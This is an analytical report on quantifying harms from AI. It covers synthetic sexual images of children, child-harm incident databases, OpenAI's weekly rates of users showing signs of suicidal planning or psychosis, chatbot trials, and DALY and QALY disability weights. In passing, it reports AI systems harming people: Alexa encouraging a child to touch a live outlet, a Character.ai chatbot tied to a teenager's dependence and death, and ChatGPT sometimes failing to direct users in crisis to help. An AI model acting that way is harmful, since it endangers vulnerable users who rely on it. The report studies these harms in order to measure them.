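The ideal study of severity would follow people who discover synthetic sexual images of themselves, and similar people who do not, for several years and compare their mental health. The closest evidence here comes from UNICEF Innocenti's surveys, which compared children who had experienced sexual abuse through digital technology in the past year with children who had not. The affected children were about four times as likely to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and about four times as likely to have hurt themselves on purpose. Their anxiety scores were about 11 percentage points higher.

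Across the 21 countries, the median risk ratio (the rate among affected children divided by the rate among the others) for suicidal thoughts or behaviour is 3.81, with national figures ranging from 1.52 in Uganda to 15.17 in Thailand. For self-harm, the median is 4.13. This is a better summary than the mean of 10.5, which is high largely because of Serbia, where the estimate is 92 and the confidence interval runs from about 10 to nearly 900.

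The fourfold difference cannot be assumed to hold for synthetic images, because UNICEF Innocenti's measure of abuse does not include the question about AI. The measure has seven items, including unwanted sexual pictures, requests for images, offers of money and blackmail. An estimated 20 million children experienced at least one of the seven in a year, and about 15 million received sexual content they did not want, so the comparison mostly describes children with that experience. Synthetic images could be more or less harmful than unwanted sexual content.

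The comparison also cannot establish how much of the difference the abuse caused. The researchers adjusted for age and gender but not for poverty, violence at home or earlier mental illness, any of which might make a child both easier to target and more likely to think about suicide. They asked about abuse and suicidal thoughts over the same year, so the thoughts may have come first in some cases. If the whole association were causal, the share of suicidal thoughts among affected children that the abuse accounts for would be

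(risk ratio − 1) ÷ risk ratio

which is 74 per cent for a ratio of 3.81. That is best treated as an upper estimate. For Uganda the same sum gives 34 per cent and for Thailand 93 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the country even before anyone corrects for other causes.

The outcome measure is also broad. The survey counted a child as having suicidal thoughts or behaviour if they answered yes to any of four questions, the mildest of which was whether they had felt that life was not worth living. This makes the results hard to convert into DALYs, which require a diagnosis or a described health state, and the survey did not diagnose depression or post-traumatic stress. Social workers and psychologists interviewed for the project reported cases of post-traumatic stress and attempted suicide after abuse of this kind. Their accounts show that such outcomes occur, but not how often, because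 professionals see the worst affected children.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether victims who know about synthetic images of themselves suffer a distinct pattern of trauma. They think the established effects of circulating images of real abuse, such as post-traumatic stress, shame and self-blame, are almost certain to persist when offenders alter or multiply those images. This inference is reasonable for people who have already been abused, but it applies less directly to a teenager whose classmate has altered a holiday photograph.

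They also cite a Thorn survey in which 84 per cent of teenagers and young adults recognised that synthetic nude images harm the people in them. This shows what young people believe about the harm, but most respondents were presumably not victims. In the same research, victims reported humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image. These reports are better evidence, but without a comparison group they cannot show how common or severe such reactions are.

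Without direct studies, an assessor can ask which causes of distress apply to both real and synthetic images. Young people in UNICEF Innocenti's interviews described fear about who had seen an image, dread that it would reappear and bullying at school, all of which can follow from a convincing fake. Others described betrayal by someone they had sent a picture to, and guilt about having sent it. These feelings would not arise in the same way if the victim had never sent anything. Part of the effect of real images should therefore also occur with synthetic images, and part probably should not, but the interviews are not enough to put a number on either. UNICEF Innocenti's statement that the consequences of synthetic images can be "just as severe" is plausible for some victims, but it is not an estimate of the average effect.

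Extortion is the clearest route from synthetic images to physical harm. An offender who has no real picture of a child can threaten to circulate a fake one. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports of financial sexual extortion, which found that 11 per cent of the reports with identifiable tactics involved fabricated images. Victims of sexual extortion commonly have symptoms of trauma, and researchers have linked the extortion to self-harm and suicide in some cases. The distress comes largely from the threat, so there is less reason to think that a fake image makes it milder.

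Synthetic material may also harm children who appear in no image. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that it may draw some users towards abusing real children, though they acknowledge that the evidence on abuse material and offending is mixed. Some population studies found fewer sexual offences where pornography was more available, but these were natural experiments and are hard to interpret. A later survey of people who use child abuse material found that heavier users were more likely to seek contact with children. This could mean that the material encourages offending, or that people already more inclined to offend use more of it. The possibility that it encourages offending belongs in a risk assessment because the physical harm is severe, but nobody has a defensible estimate of the number of victims.

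Duration is the weakest of the three inputs. The UNICEF surveys covered the past year, and their anxiety questions covered at most the past two weeks. A young woman in Brazil told the interviewers that she had searched the internet for a sexual image of herself for "years and years" without finding it. Her account shows that the fear can last a long time even when nothing further happens, but it does not show how many victims recover within months, as in case B, and how many do not, as in case C. An assessor has to assume a duration and should test how much the total changes under other assumptions. If the assessor assumes two years and the true average is six months, the total will be four times too high.

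### Incidents involving children

Researchers can also count harms using databases of AI incidents, which cover many kinds of harm and so allow psychological, dignitary and physical harms to be compared in the same set of records. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or could plausibly have done so. They took 1,143 of them from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest from two smaller databases. For each incident, they recorded one main harm to the individual child if the reports gave enough detail.

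They assigned 475 incidents to representation, dignity and social identity, 409 to psychological harm and 85 to physical harm and health. Another 135 went to autonomy and 115 to seven smaller categories, while 112 had no clear harm to an individual. Among the incidents with a category, about 39 per cent mainly concerned dignity, 34 per cent psychological harm and 7 per cent physical harm. Nearly all of the dignity incidents were sexual, with 316 involving sexualisation and 131 sexual exploitation. The psychological incidents were more varied, with compulsive use, self-harm, worsening health and exposure to toxic content each accounting for 60 to 80.

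Two members of the team coded each incident independently and settled their disagreements afterward. Before discussion, their agreement on the category of harm in a random sample of 150 incidents was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and treat results between 0.67 and 0.80 as tentative. The gap between 475 and 85 is too large for ordinary coding errors to explain, but the gap between 475 and 409 could easily change if other people did the coding.

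The rule of one main harm per incident has a larger effect. When pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, made synthetic nude images of their classmates, Jiao and colleagues coded the incident under dignity, because the harm lay in how others saw the girls. They did not separately record any anxiety or depression that followed. They coded the Sewell Setzer case, which involved a Character.ai chatbot, as physical harm because he died, and recorded his months of psychological dependence only as a failure in the product's design. Some incidents involving psychological harm are therefore counted under dignity or physical harm instead, so the figure of 409 for psychological harm is probably too low.

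The boundaries between categories are also less firm than the totals make them appear. Later in the paper, Jiao and colleagues list the Setzer case among their representative examples of psychological harm. They also include an incident in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa encouraged a child to touch a live electrical outlet, which most people would call a physical danger. An auditor using such a dataset should allow several harms per incident, or at least check how the totals change when each suicide counts as both physical and psychological harm.

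Incident counts also don't measure how many people were harmed. The Almendralejo incident had several victims, while a lawsuit about a social media feature might concern millions of children and still be one incident, so the ratio of victims can't be inferred from the figures of 475 and 85. The counts include only incidents that became public. Jiao and colleagues point out that press and legal reports favour events that are sudden, alarming and easy to take to court. The news covers a suicide or a scandal at a school but not a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends. This bias probably inflates the physical and sexual categories relative to slow psychological harm.

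The dataset does support the narrower conclusion that when AI harms a child in a way that reaches the public record, the main harm is usually one that most of the definitions in the previous section leave out. It provides no evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because the events that the frameworks largely exist to prevent have not happened yet and so cannot appear in any database.

### Chatbot users in distress

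Chatbot companies can observe their users directly, so they have data that surveys and newspapers lack. The best-known figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October. The company estimated the share of its users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, of suicidal planning, or of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot in a given week. The last column of the table multiplies these rates by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had announced that month, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

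| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit indicators | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. Multiplying by 52 doesn't give an annual figure either. The yearly total for suicidal planning would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs every week, and 62 million if they were different people each week. The actual total is somewhere between the two and can't be worked out from the weekly rate alone.

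OpenAI warns that signs this rare are difficult to measure. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and a detector identifies 900 of them but also mistakenly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,900 people, more than half of whom are not in crisis. A slightly stricter detector would flag far fewer people but miss more of those who need help. A difference between two companies' rates, or between two years at the same company, may therefore be due only to a difference in detectors.

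These rates are more than a year old, and the models and the number of users have changed since. OpenAI said at the time that its later measurements might not be comparable. In October 2026, Chakarian noted in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the company had released its first report on teenagers' use.

ABC7 Bay Area reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 per cent of the time. The figure appears to come from a test described in the same announcement, in which the new model gave acceptable responses in 91 per cent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying 1.2 million people by 9 per cent to get 108,000 failures a week would therefore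 not give a valid estimate.

### Prevalence and caused harm

The 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week are not 1.2 million people whom ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI makes the point that mental illness exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill. Some of them may use a chatbot because they are lonely or in distress. What an assessor needs is the difference that the chatbot makes:

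caused harm = number of users × (rate with the chatbot − rate the same people would have had without it)

Only the rate of suicide planning among people who have ChatGPT, 0.150 per cent in a given week, can be observed. If the rate among the same people without ChatGPT would have been 0.148 per cent, the chatbot is responsible for about 16,000 additional people planning suicide each week, which is a very serious harm. If it would have been 0.152 per cent, the chatbot is preventing the same number. OpenAI's figures are compatible with both. The dispute in the Raine case is also about what would have happened without ChatGPT, but to one person, and that cannot be observed either.

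A chatbot can also make an illness worse without changing the number of people who are ill. It might prolong an existing episode of psychosis or talk someone out of seeing a doctor. The formula would leave out this harm unless the assessor measures severity and duration as well as the number of cases.

The right comparison also depends on the decision. Judging whether chatbots have been good for public health requires comparison with a world without them. But a company deciding whether to release a model can usually release a safer version instead, so what matters is the difference in harm between the two versions. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. That estimate compares two versions, but it measures what the model writes, not the effects on people who read it. The clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one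 another between 71 and 77 per cent of the time, so even the standard is open to some dispute.

Making a sexual image of a real person without consent wrongs that person, and no comparison group is needed to establish this. It is less certain whether AI has increased the total amount of image-based abuse. In 2021, before the current tools were widespread, a national Australian study found that 7.6 per cent of people had experienced non-consensual sharing of sexual images before the age of 18. Cubitt and colleagues, who used the same question, found 6.4 per cent in 2026 and consider the two results consistent. AI may therefore have replaced other ways of committing this abuse as well as adding to it. However, the samples differ, and the question doesn't cover images that nobody shared, which is where AI might have made the most difference.

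The best way to find out whether chatbots cause harm is a randomised trial, which assigns people to different kinds of use by chance. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published one in 2025, with 981 people over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is only a correlation, and loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare kinds of use but could not measure the effect of using a chatbot at all.

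A 2025 trial at Dartmouth College gave 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either access to Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, or a place on a waiting list, which served as the control group. After four weeks, those with access had improved more. This is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce psychological harm, so assessors should not assume that the effect of chatbots is always negative. It is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots, which are designed for other purposes and whose users may talk to them for months without supervision.

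Neither trial was large enough to detect the rarest and worst outcomes. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 per cent, fewer than one of the 981 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To detect an increase from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent reliably, a trial would need more than a million people in each group. No university could run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could give a safer version of a model to a random subset of them first and compare the rates.

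## Weighing the harm with disability weights

To compare a thousand people with depression to one death, an assessor needs a number for how bad it is to live with depression. Public health researchers have published such numbers, called disability weights, since the 1990s. The scale runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. The best-known set comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project at the University of Washington that estimates how much health people lose to each disease, injury and risk. Its 2023 edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), covers 204 countries and territories.

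### How to calculate a DALY

The study adds up losses in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, either because someone died early or because they lived in worse health:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × years each person would otherwise have lived

years lived with disability = cases × duration in years × disability weight

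Suppose a fire kills one person who would have lived another 40 years and leaves two others with injuries that last ten years and have a disability weight of 0.2. The death contributes 40 DALYs and the injuries contribute 2 × 10 × 0.2 = 4, for a total of 44 DALYs. "Disability" here means any loss of health, including a week of flu.

The study calculates its yearly totals by counting everyone living with a condition that year and multiplying by the condition's weight, so a person with a five-year illness appears in five or six totals. An assessor who wants to measure the harm an AI model has caused should use the version that includes duration, because it assigns the whole loss to the event that started the condition.

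### Where the weights come from

The original weights, from 1996, came from a small group of health professionals. For the 2010 edition, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) based new weights on surveys of the general public, covering 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and another 16,328 online. For the next edition, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

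The researchers described each condition in a few plain words. The description of moderate depression, for example, mentions constant sadness, loss of interest in usual activities, poor sleep and concentration, and occasional thoughts of self-harm. Respondents then read about two imaginary people and said which was healthier. Most compared 15 pairs, which a computer chose at random.

A statistical model turns these choices into distances. If respondents split evenly over a pair, the two conditions are probably about equally severe, and if nearly everyone picks the same person, they are far apart. The model gives each condition a severity score *s* and assumes that

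probability that a respondent judges X healthier than Y = Φ(*s*ʏ − *s*ₓ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A split of 84 to 16 implies a distance of about 1, and a split of 98 to 2 a distance of about 2. Because the model fits all the pairs together, it can also place two conditions that nobody compared directly.

The scores put conditions in order, with gaps between them, but they do not connect any condition to death. For that, Salomon and colleagues asked some of the online respondents to compare health programmes, such as one that saves lives and one that prevents a condition that is not fatal. Someone who thinks that preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as preventing 2,500 cases of a lifelong condition is in effect giving it a weight of 1,000 ÷ 2,500, or 0.4. The researchers had such answers for 30 conditions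 and used them to convert every score *s* into a weight *w*, roughly according to

log(*w* ÷ (1 − *w*)) = *a* + *b* × *s*

where the answers about programmes determine *a* and *b*.

This conversion is the weakest step. In the four European countries, so many people seemed to answer the programme questions at random that Salomon and colleagues discarded those answers and reused the ones from the earlier online survey. About 93 per cent of that survey's respondents had higher education, and the researchers had recruited some of them through their own professional networks. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (2024) tied its new Dutch weights to the 2013 set, partly because members of the public still tend to answer such questions poorly online.

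An error in *a* would keep the conditions in the same order but change their weights relative to death. Suppose the true *a* is high enough to double *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) for every condition. The weight for mild depression would rise from 0.145 to about 0.25, and the weight for severe depression from 0.658 to about 0.79. The weights for mild conditions would change much more, proportionally, than those for severe ones.

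### The weights for mental and physical conditions

The table gives a selection of the weights from 2015, in order of severity.

| Condition | Weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disfigurement, level 1 | 0.011 | 0.005–0.021 |
| **Anxiety, mild** | 0.030 | 0.018–0.046 |
| Loss of one arm, with treatment | 0.039 | 0.024–0.059 |
| Disfigurement, level 2 | 0.067 | 0.044–0.096 |
| Brain injury, minor lasting effects | 0.094 | 0.063–0.133 |
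| Loss of one arm, without treatment | 0.118 | 0.079–0.167 |
| **Anxiety, moderate** | 0.133 | 0.091–0.186 |
| **Depression, mild** | 0.145 | 0.099–0.209 |
| Brain injury, moderate lasting effects | 0.231 | 0.156–0.324 |
| **Depression, moderate** | 0.396 | 0.267–0.531 |
| Disfigurement, level 3 | 0.405 | 0.275–0.546 |
| Loss of both legs, without treatment | 0.443 | 0.297–0.589 |
| **Anxiety, severe** | 0.523 | 0.362–0.677 |
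| Brain injury, severe lasting effects | 0.637 | 0.462–0.789 |
| **Depression, severe** | 0.658 | 0.477–0.807 |

Severe mental illness has some of the highest weights in the set. Acute schizophrenia has the highest, 0.778. Severe depression ranks above severe brain injury and the last phase of cancer without pain relief (0.569). A year of moderate depression counts for as much as ten years with a missing arm and a prosthesis. Mild anxiety, however, has a lower weight than the missing arm.

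The weight for severe anxiety is about 17 times the weight for mild anxiety, so an assessor who knows only that victims "suffered anxiety" can't say much about their total loss of health. Post-traumatic stress has no entry of its own because the study groups it with the anxiety disorders.

### DALYs in cases A, B and C

With these weights, an assessor can quantify the harm in the three cases of synthetic sexual abuse from the first section. If the passing anxiety in case B is moderate and lasts six months, the loss is 0.5 × 0.133 = 0.067 DALYs, or about 24 days of healthy life. If the lasting disorder in case C is moderate depression for five years, the loss is 5 × 0.396 = 1.98 DALYs. The next table shows the losses under other assumptions and, for comparison, the loss from a young person's death.

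| Case | Assumption | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| A | No loss of health | 0 |
| B | Mild anxiety for six months | 0.015 |
| B | Moderate anxiety for six months | 0.067 |
| B | Severe anxiety for six months | 0.26 |
| C | Post-traumatic stress for five years, weighted as moderate anxiety | 0.67 |
| C | Moderate depression for two years | 0.79 |
| C | Moderate depression for five years | 1.98 |
| C | Severe depression for five years | 3.29 |
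| Death | 70 years of life lost | 70 |

With the middle assumptions, one such death equals about 35 instances of case C or 1,050 of case B. The guess in the first section that one instance of case C is worth a fiftieth of a death was reasonable, since that would be 1.4 DALYs, or about three and a half years of moderate depression. The ratio also depends on how long the person who died would otherwise have lived. If they would have lived another 20 years, their death equals only about ten instances of case C.

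The uncertainty interval for moderate depression puts case C between 1.3 and 2.7 DALYs. Duration matters more, since one year of illness gives 0.4 DALYs and ten years gives 4. Depression also tends to come and go, and the weights apply to episodes, so someone who is moderately depressed for half of a five-year period loses about 1 DALY.

DALY figures from before the 2010 edition need care because the study then discounted future years, usually by 3 per cent a year. Discounting at that rate reduces 70 lost years to about 29 but hardly changes case C, so one death equals about 16 instances instead of 35. An assessor who mixes old and new figures could be wrong by a factor of two even if the disability weights are the same.

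Case A scores zero for any number of victims. It would still score zero if an employer saw the image and quietly turned the person down for a job, because missing out on a job is not a loss of health. Salomon and colleagues chose to measure loss of health rather than loss of welfare, partly because they expected people in different societies to agree more about health. The same illness may do far more damage to someone's life in a country without health or disability insurance, but the loss of health is the same.

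### Whether the weights undervalue mental harm

Respondents judged who was healthier rather than who was suffering more. CEARCH, a research group that looks for promising charitable causes, argues that people may not think of unhappiness or anxiety as unhealthy when they compare it with an obvious injury or infection. The weight for infertility suggests that the choice of question can matter a lot. It fell from 0.18 in the older set to about 0.01 when the public judged health alone, presumably because an infertile person with no other symptoms seems healthy, however unhappy they may be. Humiliation could get a low weight for the same reason. But respondents plainly regarded severe depression as unhealthy, so this objection is strongest for distress that leaves someone able to work and sleep. CEARCH also calculates that depressed patients rate depression about 20 per cent worse than the public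 does. Using the patients' ratings would raise case C from 1.98 to about 2.4 DALYs.

The study records suicide under self-harm, so its figures for depression and anxiety include no deaths. *Global priority* (2021), a report by the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, gives this as one reason why the published burden of mental illness is too low. The study's overall total does include these deaths, but an assessor who uses only the weight for depression will miss them. Suppose the illness in case C adds a 1 in 200 chance of suicide. The expected loss is 70 ÷ 200 = 0.35 DALYs, which the assessor should add to the 1.98.

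CEARCH instead raised the weight for a year of depression to 0.39, 44 per cent above its starting figure, to account for both suicide and patients' ratings. A commenter on its post objected that this risks counting suicides twice. That would certainly happen in an assessment of chatbots that already lists suicides as deaths, so it is safer to keep the original weight and add the deaths separately.

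A third objection is that the descriptions are too short. The ones for depression and anxiety do not mention shame, the fear that a picture will resurface, or friends who stop calling. Small omissions like these can change a weight substantially. The 2010 description of complete hearing loss left out the difficulty of communicating, and the weight was 0.033. When Salomon and colleagues added that difficulty, the weight rose to 0.215. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they mentioned incontinence.

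Disfigurement is perhaps the closest comparison to synthetic sexual abuse, since much of the harm comes from how other people react. The description of level 3 includes other people's discomfort, avoidance of company and thoughts of suicide, and its weight is 0.405, compared with 0.011 for level 1, a slight deformity that others notice. Respondents take social consequences into account when the description mentions them. An assessor with a research budget could describe a person whose fake sexual images are circulating at school and have that description rated in the same kind of survey.

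These corrections are all limited because a disability weight cannot exceed 1. The weight for moderate depression could therefore rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. Even then, case C would amount to 5 DALYs, and a young person's death would equal 14 such cases. The weight for mild anxiety could in principle rise by a factor of 33, so the possible error is much larger for mild distress than for serious illness. However, some people judge certain states to be worse than death, and the DALY scale cannot represent that view.

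### An estimate three times as high

In 2022, three researchers at Harvard's school of public health published the best-known recent case for a higher estimate of the burden of mental disorders. They attributed 418 million DALYs to these disorders in 2019, about 16 per cent of all health lost worldwide. The Global Burden of Disease study's classification gave 125 million, or about 5 per cent.

They reached this result partly by moving conditions between categories. They counted alcohol and drug use disorders as mental disorders, along with dementia, epilepsy, migraine and tension headache. They also counted a third of the burden of muscle and joint disorders as mental disorder, on the view that some chronic pain is psychological in origin.

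They then added early deaths. A review of earlier research had found that people with mental disorders die at about 2.2 times the rate of other people. If *p* is the share of the population with a disorder and *RR* is this ratio of death rates, the share of all deaths that the disorder accounts for is

*p*(*RR* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

With *p* at 11 per cent and a ratio of 2.2, the result is about 12 per cent of deaths. The Harvard researchers calculated natural and unnatural deaths separately. They limited the calculation for natural deaths to non-communicable diseases, and they assigned only part of the burden of suicide to mental disorders, whereas an earlier team had assigned all of it.

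The result depends heavily on these choices, and the researchers' range runs from 277 to 608 million DALYs. The formula also treats the whole difference in death rates as an effect of mental illness. Some of that difference may come from poverty or poor physical health, which can cause both mental illness and early death.

The re-estimate leaves every disability weight unchanged, which is the most important point for weighing AI harms. A year of moderate depression still has a weight of 0.396. Moving dementia and migraine into another category doesn't change what a chatbot or an image generator does to its victims. The added deaths do matter, because they suggest that serious mental illness shortens lives through physical disease as well as suicide. An assessor could add a further allowance for this to case C, but the figure of 418 million doesn't justify tripling the weight.

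### Evidence that the weights are adequate

Some specialists think the current method treats mental illness fairly. Baxter, Ferrari and colleagues (2014) compared the 2010 edition with the original in *The global burden of mental and substance use disorders* and concluded that the changes had led to "more accurate and equitable consideration" of mental disorders. Some of them had helped produce the 2010 weights, so they were not independent, but they also knew the psychiatric evidence better than most critics.

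Different groups of people also give similar answers. In the 2010 surveys, each site's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (2015) reports the European survey separately, and 82 per cent of the comparable weights fell within the 2010 uncertainty intervals. This overlap is better evidence of agreement than the correlation of 0.992 between the 2010 and 2013 weights, because the 2013 calculation included all the 2010 data.

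People seem to agree more about the order of conditions than about their exact weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* draws on a 2019 survey of 37,318 people. Its weights correlated highly with the 2013 weights, but those for 55 of 226 conditions differed by more than a factor of two. An assessor should probably treat a factor of two as the ordinary margin of error for a single weight.

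Respondents who imagined that both people in a pair would have their conditions for life ranked the conditions in almost the same way as respondents who imagined that both would have them for a week. This supports using one weight for short and long illnesses. It does not show that five years of depression is exactly ten times as bad as six months of it, because nobody compared a long illness with a short one.

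This evidence makes it hard to argue that the public dismisses mental illness or that the weights reflect the views of a few experts. It doesn't answer the objection about suffering, because people in every country answered the same question about health. For diagnosed illness like that in case C, the weights are a sound starting point if the assessor adds expected deaths and checks whether doubling the weight would change the decision. They are a worse guide to distress that never becomes an illness.

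### Sexual violence as a cause of lost health

The Global Burden of Disease study assigns weights to illnesses and injuries, not to the acts that cause them, so it has no disability weight for rape or sexual abuse. It treats sexual violence as a risk factor, as it does smoking. Researchers estimate how much more common each illness is among survivors, combine this with the number of survivors, and attribute a share of the illness's DALYs to the violence.

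*Disease burden attributable to intimate partner violence against females and sexual violence* (Flor, Spencer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 2023, 1.01 billion people aged 15 and over had experienced sexual violence as children. It attributes 290,000 deaths and 32.2 million DALYs (uncertainty interval 16.4 to 52.5 million) that year to this violence. It attributes another 145,000 deaths and 18.5 million DALYs to partner violence against women, which 608 million women and girls had experienced. Among women aged 15 to 49, partner violence was the fourth largest risk factor for lost health worldwide, and childhood sexual violence was the fifth.

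Mental harm accounts for most of this burden. For childhood sexual violence, self-harm contributes the most, at 6.7 million DALYs, followed by schizophrenia and anxiety disorders at just over 4 million each. The estimates for schizophrenia and anxiety are weak, since their uncertainty intervals extend below zero. Flor and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed standard for deciding when an association between violence and illness is causal.

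Dividing 32.2 million DALYs by 1.01 billion survivors gives about 0.03 DALYs per person in 2023, or 12 days of healthy life. That is close to the weight for mild anxiety. The figure averages people who recovered long ago with people who are severely ill and people who died that year, and covers only one year, so it may seem very low for such a serious crime. If the loss continued at the same rate for 50 years, it would total about 1.6 DALYs per person, not far below case C. The figure also covers only lost health. Flor and colleagues call this violence a violation of human rights, but a survivor who never becomes ill, like the person in case A, adds nothing to their total.

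The published burden depends heavily on which illnesses researchers have studied. The previous edition linked childhood sexual violence to two health outcomes. After a new review of the evidence, the 2023 edition links it to 14. Survivors already had the other conditions, but the earlier edition did not attribute them to the violence.

The definition still excludes abuse without physical contact. Flor and colleagues count unwanted intercourse or other sexual contact, such as touching, before the age of 18. An earlier analysis, *Health effects associated with exposure to intimate partner violence against women* (2023), set the age limit at 15. The definition of partner violence also excludes psychological abuse and coercive control. Flor and colleagues explain that researchers have not agreed on how to measure these and that there is too little evidence on their effects. Their analysis requires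 at least three studies that link a form of violence to a health outcome. For psychological partner violence, four outcomes had enough evidence to test, and only major depression showed a significant association.

Synthetic sexual abuse therefore contributes nothing to the 32.2 million DALYs. If a victim becomes depressed, the illness still counts in the study's total for depression, but nobody attributes it to the abuse. This omission does not show that the abuse is harmless. It is also unsafe to apply the risks for contact abuse to fake images, which may do less damage on average, or damage of a different kind. Until there are studies of victims of synthetic abuse, it is better to estimate their illnesses directly, as in cases B and C, and to record the wider burden as "not estimated" instead of zero.

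## Weighing the harm with QALYs and wellbeing measures

The disability weights used in DALYs come from asking people which of two imaginary patients is healthier, whereas quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, come from asking people how much of their own life they would give up to avoid a condition. Someone might not call a humiliated and frightened person unhealthy, yet still give up a good deal to avoid that position. QALYs should therefore capture more of a psychological harm than DALYs do, though in practice how much they capture depends heavily on which questionnaire researchers use and whose answers they accept.

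One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in a worse state:

QALYs = years lived × quality weight

*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of a condition that starts at age 20, halves the patient's quality of life and brings death forward from 80 to 70. The patient has 50 × 0.5 = 25 QALYs left instead of 60, losing 25 to worse health and 10 to early death.

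### How researchers make a quality weight

Most quality weights in British health policy start from the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on five dimensions of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each dimension, and a version from 2009 has five. A person's answers form a five-digit profile. On the three-level version, 11212 describes someone who has some problems with usual activities, is moderately anxious or depressed, and has no problems on the other three dimensions.

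A value set turns each profile into a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains that each problem subtracts a fixed amount, or decrement, from the score.

Researchers derive the decrements from time trade-off interviews. The interviewer describes a health state and offers a choice between ten years in that state and a shorter time in full health, then varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two equally good. Someone who regards ten years in the state as equal to eight healthy years gives the state a weight of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

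Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. For them, the current method adds ten healthy years before the bad ones. The respondent compares those 20 years with *x* years in full health, and the weight is (*x* − 10) ÷ 10. Someone who considers six healthy years equal to the 20 years would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the weight is −0.4. The DALY scale stops at 1 and has no equivalent of these negative weights. The QALY scale is also limited, because no answer can go below −1. A commenter on CEARCH's report points out that British answers cluster at −1, so some respondents would probably have gone lower.

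### Depression, pain and mobility in the British value sets

NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, relied for more than two decades on a value set that Paul Dolan published in 1997, based on 1993 interviews. In 2018, Nancy Devlin and colleagues published a set for England based on the five-level questionnaire. The table shows how much each set deducts for moderate and extreme problems.

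| Dimension | UK 1997, some problems | UK 1997, extreme problems | England 2018, moderate problems | England 2018, extreme problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.314 | 0.076 | 0.274 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.214 | 0.080 | 0.203 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.184 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.386 | 0.084 | 0.335 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 | 0.104 | 0.289 |

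The 1997 set also subtracts 0.081 if the person has any problem at all, and a further 0.269 if any problem is extreme. The weight for 11212 is therefore

1 − 0.081 − 0.036 − 0.071 = 0.812

This profile is a reasonable description of the person in case C, who develops a lasting disorder. The loss is 0.188 QALYs a year, or 0.94 over five years. If the same person ticks "extremely" instead of "moderately" anxious or depressed, the weight falls to

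1 − 0.081 − 0.036 − 0.236 − 0.269 = 0.378

and the five-year loss rises to 3.11 QALYs. Setting both against a young person's death, at 70 years in full health, one death equals about 74 cases on the first description and 23 on the second. The DALY calculation for moderate depression gave 35. An assessor using the old set should find out how victims actually answered, because a single tick changes the result by a factor of more than three.

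In the 1997 set, extreme anxiety or depression lowers a person's score less than extreme pain or being confined to bed. Some states score below zero, which means worse than being dead, but mental suffering alone can't produce such a score, however severe it is. Someone who is extremely depressed, cannot wash or dress and cannot carry on any usual activity, but has no pain or trouble walking, scores 0.106. Someone who is in extreme pain and confined to bed, with no other problems, scores −0.050.

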